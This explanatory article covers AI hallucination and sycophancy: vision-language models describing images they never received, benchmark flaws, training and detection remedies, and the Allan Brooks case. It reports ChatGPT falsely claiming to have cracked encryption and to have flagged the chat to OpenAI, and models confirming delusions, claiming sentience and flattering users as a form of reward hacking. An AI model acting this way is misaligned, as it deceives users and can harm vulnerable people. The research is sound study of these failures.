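It is unclear how much these penalties deter. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 361 in 2026 up to mid-October, so the early, well-publicised sanctions did not stop the problem from growing as more lawyers used AI. Charlotin attributes the recent fall mainly to better technology. The penalties probably deter people who represent themselves even less, since many of them may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

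Scientific publishers have been much slower to act than courts. At the time of the audits, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected medical papers, and journals had retracted only two of the 619 affected papers in science and engineering. This delay matters because other researchers may rely on the fakes, and Topaz told Columbia Nursing that other papers had already cited some of the invented references. One exception is the preprint site arXiv, which now threatens to ban authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output, including hallucinated sources.

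In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a US appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a reason to report a fake citation as soon as they discover it, before the other side has to spend time and money exposing it, as Bistro did.

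## Answers about images that were never supplied

Someone who reads an AI-written report on an X-ray often can't tell whether the model received the X-ray. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without supplying the images. The models usually answered anyway, confidently describing images they had never received. The researchers call these descriptions mirages.

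The tested systems are vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a component called the projector converts these into a form the language model can process along with the words. If an upload fails, the language model receives only the words and continues from them as it would from any other text.

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages, in which the model received no picture, from hallucinations, in which it invents a detail of a picture it did receive. They point out that a mirage can contain a correct answer. If "hallucination" covers any unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, a mirage counts as one even when the answer is right.

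### Describing a missing picture

The main test, Phantom-0, consists of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates. The researchers sent the questions as plain text, without images, and used GPT-5 to check whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. They counted replies that did neither as mirages. The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

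The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number as BYR 3342 and counted 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models when the researchers added an instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data". Evaluators often use such instructions because they improve accuracy when there is an image. When there isn't one, the instruction probably implies that there is. The same models noticed a missing image more often in ordinary chat apps than through the API, the interface that developers build on, but the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed this advantage.

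The exact rates are uncertain because the judge was given only the replies. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) used the same judging instructions with a smaller model, which counted 33 of 136 replies about blank images as mirages. A second judge, given more information, found that those replies acknowledged the problem. GPT-5 may be a better judge, but some of the Phantom-0 mirages could be errors of the same kind.

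Asadi and colleagues also examined which diagnoses a model invents. Without supplying any images, they asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a brain scan, a chest X-ray, a heart trace, a pathology slide and a mole, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but more answers named a disease. The diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

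The prompt for this test listed one attachment and asked for a final diagnosis, which pushed the model towards finding something. The test also covered only one model, and in Phantom-0, GPT-5 described a nonexistent chest X-ray as normal. Still, the prompt resembles what a model might receive when a medical app records an attachment but fails to pass it on. The patient could then get an urgent, baseless diagnosis.

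### Benchmark scores without the images

The researchers next removed the images from six established benchmarks and compared each model's accuracy with its usual score. Four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

These percentages overstate how well the models could answer without the images, because they include lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of the questions correctly with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. But the questions have five options, so random guessing would score 20%. Above that level, GPT-5.1 kept 23.8 of 41.5 points, or 57%. The problem is worse in VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark with yes-or-no questions. If a model scored 70% on those questions with the images, random guessing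 would score 50%, which is 71% of the model's accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues also claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. The counts they publish for a later step contradict this. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images, and images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 37.9% without images, and images added 39.9 points. The broader finding still holds, since all the scores without images are well above chance.

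Their most striking result comes from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers. On a held-out test, it outperformed every leading vision-language model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

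The result shows that a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a system can read X-rays, not that a text model can diagnose chest disease without one. The model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, so it could learn which wording tends to go with which answer. The radiologists presumably had no such training and little reason to look for patterns in the wording.

### Why accuracy fell when GPT-5.1 had to guess

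Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks with the images missing, and its accuracy fell on all three when they added a statement that the image had been removed and an instruction to take its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 university subjects, the model did better without the added text in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

They think this happens because the model works in two ways. When it treats the image as missing, it reasons cautiously from the question and rules out unlikely options. Otherwise it proceeds as if there were an image, and describes a picture based on associations and hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when guessing. In support, they found that just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images.

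That finding also suggests a simpler explanation. Public benchmark questions often end up in training data, and the usual prompt resembles them. A sentence about a missing image makes the prompt less familiar, which could weaken the model's recall without any switch between ways of reasoning. The added instruction also included a request for written reasons, so the sentence about the missing image was not the only change. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the internal mechanism. Researchers could separate the explanations by adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length and checking whether accuracy falls as much.

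Whatever the cause, the drop matters for benchmark design. Designers often ask a model to guess the answers without images, then remove the questions it gets right. If models do worse when asked to guess, this method will miss some questions that don't need an image. MMMU-Pro's designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the four-option questions correctly without images.

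### Separating faulty benchmarks from faulty models

The benchmark and Phantom-0 results support different criticisms. The benchmark prompts for multiple-choice questions told the model to select exactly one answer. A model that obeyed and used clues in the wording did nothing wrong, and its high score shows that the questions reveal too much about their answers. In Phantom-0, nothing forced the model to choose an option. It could have replied that there was no image, so those failures show a fault in the model.

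Ahmed and colleagues tested how much models depend on images in general by putting 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the images. The table gives averages across the five models for six of the benchmarks. The last column is the share of questions on which the models acknowledged the missing image.

| Benchmark | Correct without image | Correct with image | Acknowledged missing image |
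|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 12% | 89% | 43% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 9% | 84% | 49% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 31% | 67% | 36% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | 61% | 74% | 13% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 57% | 60% | 0% |
| MedXpertQA (medical exams) | 41% | 43% | 3% |

The models clearly use images when they need to read a document. On MicroVQA and MedXpertQA, images barely improved accuracy, which may mean the answers can be inferred from the question text or the models can't interpret the images well enough. The models acknowledged a missing image most often on the benchmarks where images helped most. The figures are rough, partly because GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions asked without images, and the accuracy columns exclude those cases.

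Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean to repair existing benchmarks. It removes every question that at least one of the models under comparison can answer without the image, then tests the models on the rest with the images restored. With three models, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | All questions, with images | All questions, without images | Remaining questions, with images |
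|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

B-Clean also removes many valid questions by accident. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions ($1 - 0.8^3$), so many of the questions removed may be ones that a model guessed correctly by luck. B-Clean also keeps only the questions that every model answered wrongly without the image. A model that still relies on the wording when it has the image will tend to repeat its wrong answer, which could explain why GPT-5.1 scored below chance on the remaining MicroVQA questions. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using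 the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

### What it costs a model to ignore the image

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train these models. In ordinary training, a model receives an image $V$, a question $Q$ and the correct answer $A$, and its penalty, or loss, depends on the probability it gave to that answer. Let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the lowest possible average loss, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ be the lowest that a model can reach if it ignores every image. The difference is

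$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^* = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here $H(A \mid Q)$ is the entropy of the answer given the question, or how uncertain the answer is once we know the question. $H(A \mid Q, V)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we also have the image. The difference, $I(A;V \mid Q)$, is the conditional mutual information, or how much the image reduces that uncertainty. If the question nearly determines the answer, a model loses very little by ignoring the image.

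Suppose the question is "Does this X-ray show a fracture?" and the image always settles it, so that $H(A \mid Q, V)$ is zero. If the answer is "no" 90% of the time, ignoring the image costs

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

If the answer is "no" 99% of the time, a model that has learned only this frequency has an average loss of about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability. Learning the frequency therefore removes about 0.92 bits of the loss, and learning to read X-rays can remove only the remaining 0.08.

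The argument is weaker when the question reveals less. At 90%, reading the image still removes nearly half of the loss of a model with no information, so training puts substantial pressure on the model to use the image. Ahmed and colleagues add that the language part of the system is already heavily trained at the start, so it can reduce the loss quickly and leave little pressure on the visual part to improve. Even so, the table shows that models learn to read documents, where ignoring the image would greatly increase the loss.

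A low cost for ignoring images can't fully explain mirages, because a model that reads every supplied image perfectly might still invent one when none is supplied. The researchers' second argument covers this case. Ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss does not depend on how the model responds to them. They suggest that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

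$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\,\hat{p}(v \mid q)\,dv$$

The left side is the probability of answer $a$ to question $q$ with no image. On the right, $\hat{p}(v \mid q)$ is the probability that image $v$ accompanies that question, estimated from the training data. People tend to collect and publish medical images because they show something noteworthy, so the average would lean towards disease. This fits the skew in Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses, but Ahmed and colleagues assume that the model averages over images in this way and do not measure whether it does.

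### Training a model to decline

Their method, TIDE, changes the training in two stages. The first stage trains only the projector, to connect each question with the right image. For each question, the system compares five candidates, of which one is correct. It gives each a score $s_k$, the cosine similarity between its representation and that of the question. With the correct image numbered 0, the loss is

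$$-\ln \frac{e^{s_0/0.2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} e^{s_k/0.2}}$$

If the scores don't depend on the image, all five are equal and the loss is $\ln 5$, about 1.61. If the correct image scores 0.6 and the others score 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.43. So this loss rewards telling images apart, which the ordinary loss barely does when the question alone reveals the answer.

The second stage provides the examples that ordinary training lacks. Each question appears four times: with its own image, with a blank image, with a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray), and with a wrong image of a different kind. The model learns to answer in the first case and decline in the other three. The researchers turned 3,000 questions into 12,000 examples and used them to train small adapters in the language model.

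They applied TIDE to ten open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and repeated the training of some with different random seeds, for 15 runs in total. The test used 1,000 new questions with the same four kinds of image. GPT-5.5 judged the replies using captions that described what each model had received. Before training, the models produced mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images. After training, the rate fell in all 15 runs, to between 2.9% and 18.1%.

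Training that reduces mirages can also cause false abstention, in which a model declines to answer about a valid image. Across four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, false abstention ranged from 0.035 to 0.250 and was highest in the runs with the fewest mirages. A run of another model, InternVL3-8B, had the lowest mirage rate, 0.029, but it declined 44% of the valid images, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 0.529 before training to 0.359. Developers can reduce false abstention after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one Qwen run, this cut false abstention from 0.292 to 0.100 but raised the mirage rate from 0.060 to 0.103.

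Ahmed and colleagues also varied the examples in the second stage. The table shows mirage rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after second-stage training alone.

| Examples used for training | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.724 | 0.372 | 0.246 | 0.016 |
| Valid images only | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.000 |
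| Valid and blank images | 0.000 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.000 |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 0.912 | 0.720 | 0.688 | 0.004 |
| All four kinds | 0.000 | 0.170 | 0.014 | 0.222 |

Fine-tuning on valid images alone made mirages almost universal, which suggests that a hospital could make a model less safe by fine-tuning it on correct data. Teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions in general did not help much. Reducing mirages required training it on blank and wrong images. This supports the argument about missing training examples more than the one about the consequences of ignoring images.

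The first stage seems to contribute little. By itself, it increased mirages in 14 of the 15 runs, according to a judge that read only the replies. Running it before the second stage left the result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B essentially unchanged. The paper proves that a contrast between images rules out models that ignore them. This proof also applies to a different version of the loss, but a model trained with that version stayed near its original mirage rate.

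The evaluation has limits too. The judge agreed only moderately with human labels and tended to overcount mirages. The test images came from the same procedure as the training images, so the models may do worse when images go missing in other ways. On MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, one TIDE model's mirage rate still fell from 0.380 to 0.052 with no loss of accuracy. That is encouraging, but the researchers also constructed the blank and wrong images for this test.

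### Wrong images of the right kind

Most of the remaining mirages involve wrong images of the same kind as the right one. On average over the four Qwen runs, TIDE reduced the mirage rate from 0.739 to 0.004 on blank images and from 0.237 to 0.035 on images of a different kind, but only from 0.375 to 0.244 on images of the same kind. The order of difficulty was the same in all 15 runs.

A model can reject a black rectangle whatever the question is, and a street scene once it detects that the question is about an X-ray. To reject another patient's X-ray, it has to check whether that particular image shows what the question describes. The remaining mirages were most common on chest X-rays, which all look broadly alike. Similarity can't be the full explanation, because its link to mirages was weaker within a single kind of image.

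People find these cases hard too. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 replies about wrong images of the same kind, compared with 13 of 140 about blank ones. For some questions, the image may not contain enough information to tell whether it is the right one. If a doctor asks whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia and the system attaches another patient's X-ray, the model can describe that X-ray correctly and still mislead the doctor. Training can't fix this unless something in the image or the question identifies the patient. The surrounding software has to match the image to the patient's records, just as it can check that a file is attached before it calls the model.

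### Detecting mirages

Software can also check the image against the question. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque et al., 2026) does this with CLIP, a separate model that measures how well an image and a text match. The detector tracks how the match between the question and parts of the image changes across CLIP's layers, and withholds the answer if the image seems blank or unrelated to the question. On 19,004 samples, 14 vision-language models had mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%, and the detector reduced this to 7.5%.

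A detector can only block an answer, whereas training can also improve the model's answers to valid questions. Ahmed and colleagues compared TIDE on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a detector of this type that used a similar matching model. Both had a mirage rate of 0.060, and the detector rejected slightly fewer valid images (0.258 versus 0.292). But the trained model answered 45% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 38% for the system with the detector. Simply telling the model to abstain when the image didn't support an answer gave a mirage rate of 0.070 and a false abstention rate of 0.380.

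None of these methods shows whether a model used an image that it did receive. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for signs of this in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. They ran each question with and without its image. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the reply it gave with the image "mirage-like". If the model said without the image that it couldn't answer, they labelled the reply "non-mirage-like". To stop the probes from relying on the topic of the question, they used reworded versions of the same question that led to different labels.

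Simple linear probes on these pairs were right 57% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, the benchmark and the part of the network. Chance is 50%, and a classifier given only the text of the replies scored 45% to 67%. Probes on the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% in one case. This is not surprising, because the labels themselves come from comparing the replies with and without the image.

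The labels also don't reliably show whether the model used the image. Suppose a model guesses "no fracture" without an X-ray, then examines a normal X-ray carefully and again concludes "no fracture". The second reply may closely match the first, so it would count as mirage-like even though the model used the image. A better test would supply an X-ray with a fracture and see whether the answer changes, which is the general test of whether output depends on what is true.

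Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model forms an internal representation of a false image, and in the other, it answers from the wording alone. On VQA-RAD, 98% of the questions with mirage-like replies seemed to need the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. VQA-RAD was also the only one of the three where the question text made the correct answer less probable on average than a prompt with no content. The researchers take this as a sign that false images are more common on VQA-RAD. They present the distinction as a hypothesis because they did not test whether changing the activations would change the replies. If it is right, removing clues from the wording of questions would prevent only the mirages that rely on wording alone.

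### Missing-image tests by developers

Developers knew about the problem before it had a name. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing images and other obstacles, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

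This improvement didn't last. In December, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results for the next two versions on CharXiv without images, split by how strictly the prompt controlled the answer's form.

| Prompt | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output requirements | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output requirements | 34.1% | 54% |

A strict prompt might tell the model to output only an integer, which leaves no room to mention that the image is missing. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 prioritized following such instructions over abstaining. That can explain only part of the change, because the rate also rose by 20 points under lenient prompts. The 9% for GPT-5 may not be comparable with the later figures, since the first test did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

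Following instructions does not have to interfere this much with abstaining. When Ahmed and colleagues told the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly, its mirage rate rose from 0.447 to 0.899. After TIDE, the same instruction raised it only from 0.139 to 0.156. A similar method might help larger commercial models, but no one has published a test of this.

Results for newer models are harder to compare. The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) do not include the missing-image test, but OpenAI reports that in health conversations the model was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context when information might be missing. Anthropic tests how its models respond to missing context, and according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.8%, up from 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That test isn't specific to images, and Sonnet 4.6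 was among the five models that almost never acknowledged a missing image on the microscopy and medical exam questions.

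## A long conversation that confirmed a user's false belief

Sometimes the user makes a false claim and the model confirms it. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. One of the best-documented cases involves Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter from near Toronto who had not finished high school. In May 2025, he spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that threatened the world's encryption.

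### Three weeks with ChatGPT

Brooks later gave the New York Times his whole transcript. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated copy of the newspaper's investigation, he began by asking ChatGPT to explain pi. When he then remarked that physics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thinks this is where the replies changed from fairly accurate to flattering. Eight hours after the first question, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT replied that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci.

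The ideas grew into a theory called Chronoarithmics, in which numbers "emerge" over time. When Brooks wanted proof, ChatGPT falsely claimed to have cracked standard encryption in a simulation. It then told him to warn people, so he wrote to computer security professionals and government agencies, but only one person replied. The experts' silence was weak evidence against the theory, but ChatGPT said it showed how serious his findings were.

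Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He then confronted ChatGPT, which wrote after a long exchange that the discovery was not real. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the formulas for the newspaper, said they mixed the technical and informal meanings of the same words.

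*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also studied the transcript. Near the end, Brooks wanted ChatGPT to report itself. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and later said that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted. It had no way to do this. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet he found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added such a feature. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

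ChatGPT's admission that the theory was false is therefore weak evidence that its answers had started to depend on what was true. By then Brooks had stopped believing in the theory, so agreeing with him happened to produce a true statement. He then wanted to hear that OpenAI would investigate, and ChatGPT told him it would.

### How agreement builds on itself

Once Brooks had proposed a theory and ChatGPT had called it revolutionary, ChatGPT had to continue a text that included both statements. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who add to a scene rather than stop it. A chatbot that is continuing a story about a world-changing discovery is unlikely to advise the user to get some sleep and talk to a friend.

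Training also favours agreement. During post-training, people rate a model's replies, and Toner points out that users tend to like being told that they are great. A model can then earn a higher reward by praising users whether or not they deserve it, which is a form of reward hacking. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because users complained that it flattered them too much. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, writes that the company hadn't run the right tests to catch this. Brooks's conversation began in May, so going back to the earlier version had not removed the problem.

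The user completes the loop by treating each reply as fresh evidence. By Bayes' rule, if $T$ means that the theory is true and $F$ that it is false, the odds after $n$ independent confirmations should be

$$\frac{P(T \mid n \text{ confirmations})}{P(F \mid n \text{ confirmations})} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)}\left(\frac{P(\text{confirm} \mid T)}{P(\text{confirm} \mid F)}\right)^{n}$$

Even a sceptical user with modest trust in a chatbot can end up convinced by repeated confirmation. Suppose the user starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a theory is true and assumes that the chatbot is 1.2 times as likely to confirm a true theory as a false one (both numbers are invented). Fifty confirmations multiply the odds by about 9,100, raising them to about 9 to 1, or a probability of about 90%.

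The user's mistake is assuming a ratio of 1.2. If the chatbot would confirm the theory whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1, and fifty confirmations should leave the odds at 1 to 1,000. Such confirmations fail Nozick's sensitivity condition. Brooks's reality checks also weren't independent, because the chatbot generated each answer from text that already contained its earlier ones.

### The same claim in a fresh conversation

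DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong dates for Kalai's birthday because it had never learned the right one, so a new conversation could not have helped. But Brooks did benefit from starting one with Gemini, which rejected the theory when he presented all of it in his first message.

The journalists then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of fewer than 20 messages from the conversation and asked each for the next reply. Wherever the excerpt started, both models responded much as ChatGPT had. For example, when Brooks wrote that he was obsessed with the conversation and hadn't eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

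This suggests that the context, rather than a lack of knowledge, caused the failure, but the comparison is informal. Brooks may have used a different version of Gemini, and he asked it to assess the theory, whereas the journalists asked for the next reply in an existing conversation. A proper experiment would put the same question to the same model with and without the conversation history. The excerpts were also short, so a model may go along with a false belief without a very long conversation, even if a person needs weeks to become convinced.

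Measuring semantic entropy within Brooks's conversation would probably not have detected the error, because repeated samples of a reply would all have endorsed the theory. Asking again in a new chat is a better check, but only if that chat doesn't use information from earlier ones. Since February 2025, ChatGPT has had a memory feature, on by default, that brings in such information.

### Training models to be warmer

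The strongest controlled evidence on sycophancy comes from an Oxford Internet Institute study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a training set of 3,667 message pairs.

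The researchers then compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. They also tested versions of the questions in which the user expressed a feeling or a false belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and tells him he is right. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were.

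| What the user's message contained | Additional errors |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task, so an increase of 7 points is large. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of "10 to 30" points, but that range is not the average effect. The figures in the table come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little.

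Ibrahim and colleagues checked other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama on one test, so training had not simply damaged them. Shorter replies explained little of the gap in error rates. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Prompting a model to be warm, without training it, also caused errors, but according to the preprint the effect was weaker and less consistent.

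The experiments show that a change in style can make a model agree with more false statements. It's unclear exactly what the models learned, because a warmer rewrite of a correction may also be vaguer. The experiments also used single questions with known answers, while a user in a situation like Brooks's asks about something vague over thousands of messages.

### Tests over many turns

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced psychosis-bench, a set of 16 cases in which a delusion develops gradually over 12 user turns. The cases come in pairs, with the same theme stated openly in one and only implied in the other. A second model scores the replies on whether they confirm the delusion, enable harm, or suggest help. Because the user's messages are the same whatever the model replies, the test makes it easy to compare models but can't show whether a model's agreement makes the user's beliefs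 more extreme.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) used simulated users, built from people's Reddit histories, who respond to the model's messages. In one paraphrased conversation, GPT-5 comments on Mira, a character the user has imagined. By the fifth turn, GPT-5 describes her as "like someone who's been real all along", and by the sixth it says she sounds like "memory rather than fantasy". Each turn on the user's side gets a delusion score, so researchers can track changes over the conversation. But the simulated user is also a language model, and it may go along with GPT-5 more readily than a person would.

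Most such tests use the API, as the journalists did with Claude and Gemini. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the API with the ordinary chat window in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Human raters described GPT-4o as reinforcing delusions and claiming to be conscious. Their comments on GPT-5 were more favorable, and one wrote that it "de-escalated the user's more delusional impulses". But another complained that GPT-5 "still keeps entertaining the ideas", and a third said it redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. These individual remarks don't show how often each behavior occurred, but they suggest that GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o while still sometimes reinforcing delusions.

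*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that single-prompt tests miss harm that accumulates over a conversation. Its protocol includes users whose delusions concern the AI. A chatbot that claimed to be conscious would give these users evidence for their delusions.

### Logs from people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often these behaviours occur in the worst cases. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many of them members of a support group, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They defined 28 features and used a version of Gemini 3 to label every message for them. On a sample of 560 labels, the model's agreement with the researchers was moderate (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and close to the researchers'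 agreement with one another (0.61).

The chatbots showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of their messages and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

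Messages about romance and messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues note that these topics could either prolong a conversation or result from its length. We can't tell from this sample how common these messages are among ordinary users, because the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. Without logs from people who came to no harm, we don't know whether 80% is unusually high.

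Adler's figures for Brooks have the same weakness. He ran classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages and praise of the user's uniqueness in more than 90%. The results do show that OpenAI had a tool that could have flagged this conversation.

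### Whether chatbots cause mental illness

These studies show that models often confirm false beliefs, but not that they cause psychosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis" instead of the popular term "AI psychosis" because nobody has yet established a causal link. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* notes that the popular term is not a clinical diagnosis and covers both new delusions and existing ones that deepen. A chatbot could easily deepen an existing delusion without being able to cause a new one.

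The blog post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* asks whether chatbots are driving people mad or "just catching the attention of people who were crazy already". A very long conversation could also be a symptom rather than a cause, since a person entering a manic episode may sleep little and write a great deal. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* cites evidence that a disproportionate number of cases are first episodes of psychosis, which counts against the idea that chatbots affect only people who are already patients. But clinicians told TIME that people without a diagnosis may have had undetected risk factors. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Stevie Chancellor, who worked on the study of chat logs, says that AI can start the decline but does not create the biological conditions that make a person prone to delusions.

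Clinicians disagree even about Brooks's case. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, read hundreds of pages of his chats and saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". She considered his cannabis use significant, but Brooks said he had smoked for decades without trouble. The therapist he started seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. If the therapist is right, the case is more worrying in one respect, because a chatbot convinced a healthy person of something absurd. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is now suing OpenAI, so a court may have to consider what caused his false belief.

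In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Pulitzer Center. OpenAI warned that the estimate could change significantly. The estimate also doesn't establish whether chatbots caused these signs, because many people in a group that large would show them in any week without a chatbot. Comparing similar people who used more and less sycophantic models, for example before and after a developer changed its model, would be more useful.

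On current evidence, chatbots probably make some delusions worse, because they agree at any hour with people who badly need to be challenged. It is much less clear how often they cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

### Remedies and their false alarms

In August 2025 OpenAI announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Adler recommends nudging users to start new chats, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features can degrade in long ones. Both ideas are sensible, but short excerpts were enough to cause the problem in Claude and Gemini, which suggests that shorter conversations won't fix everything. OpenAI has claimed success in reducing the problem, but Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

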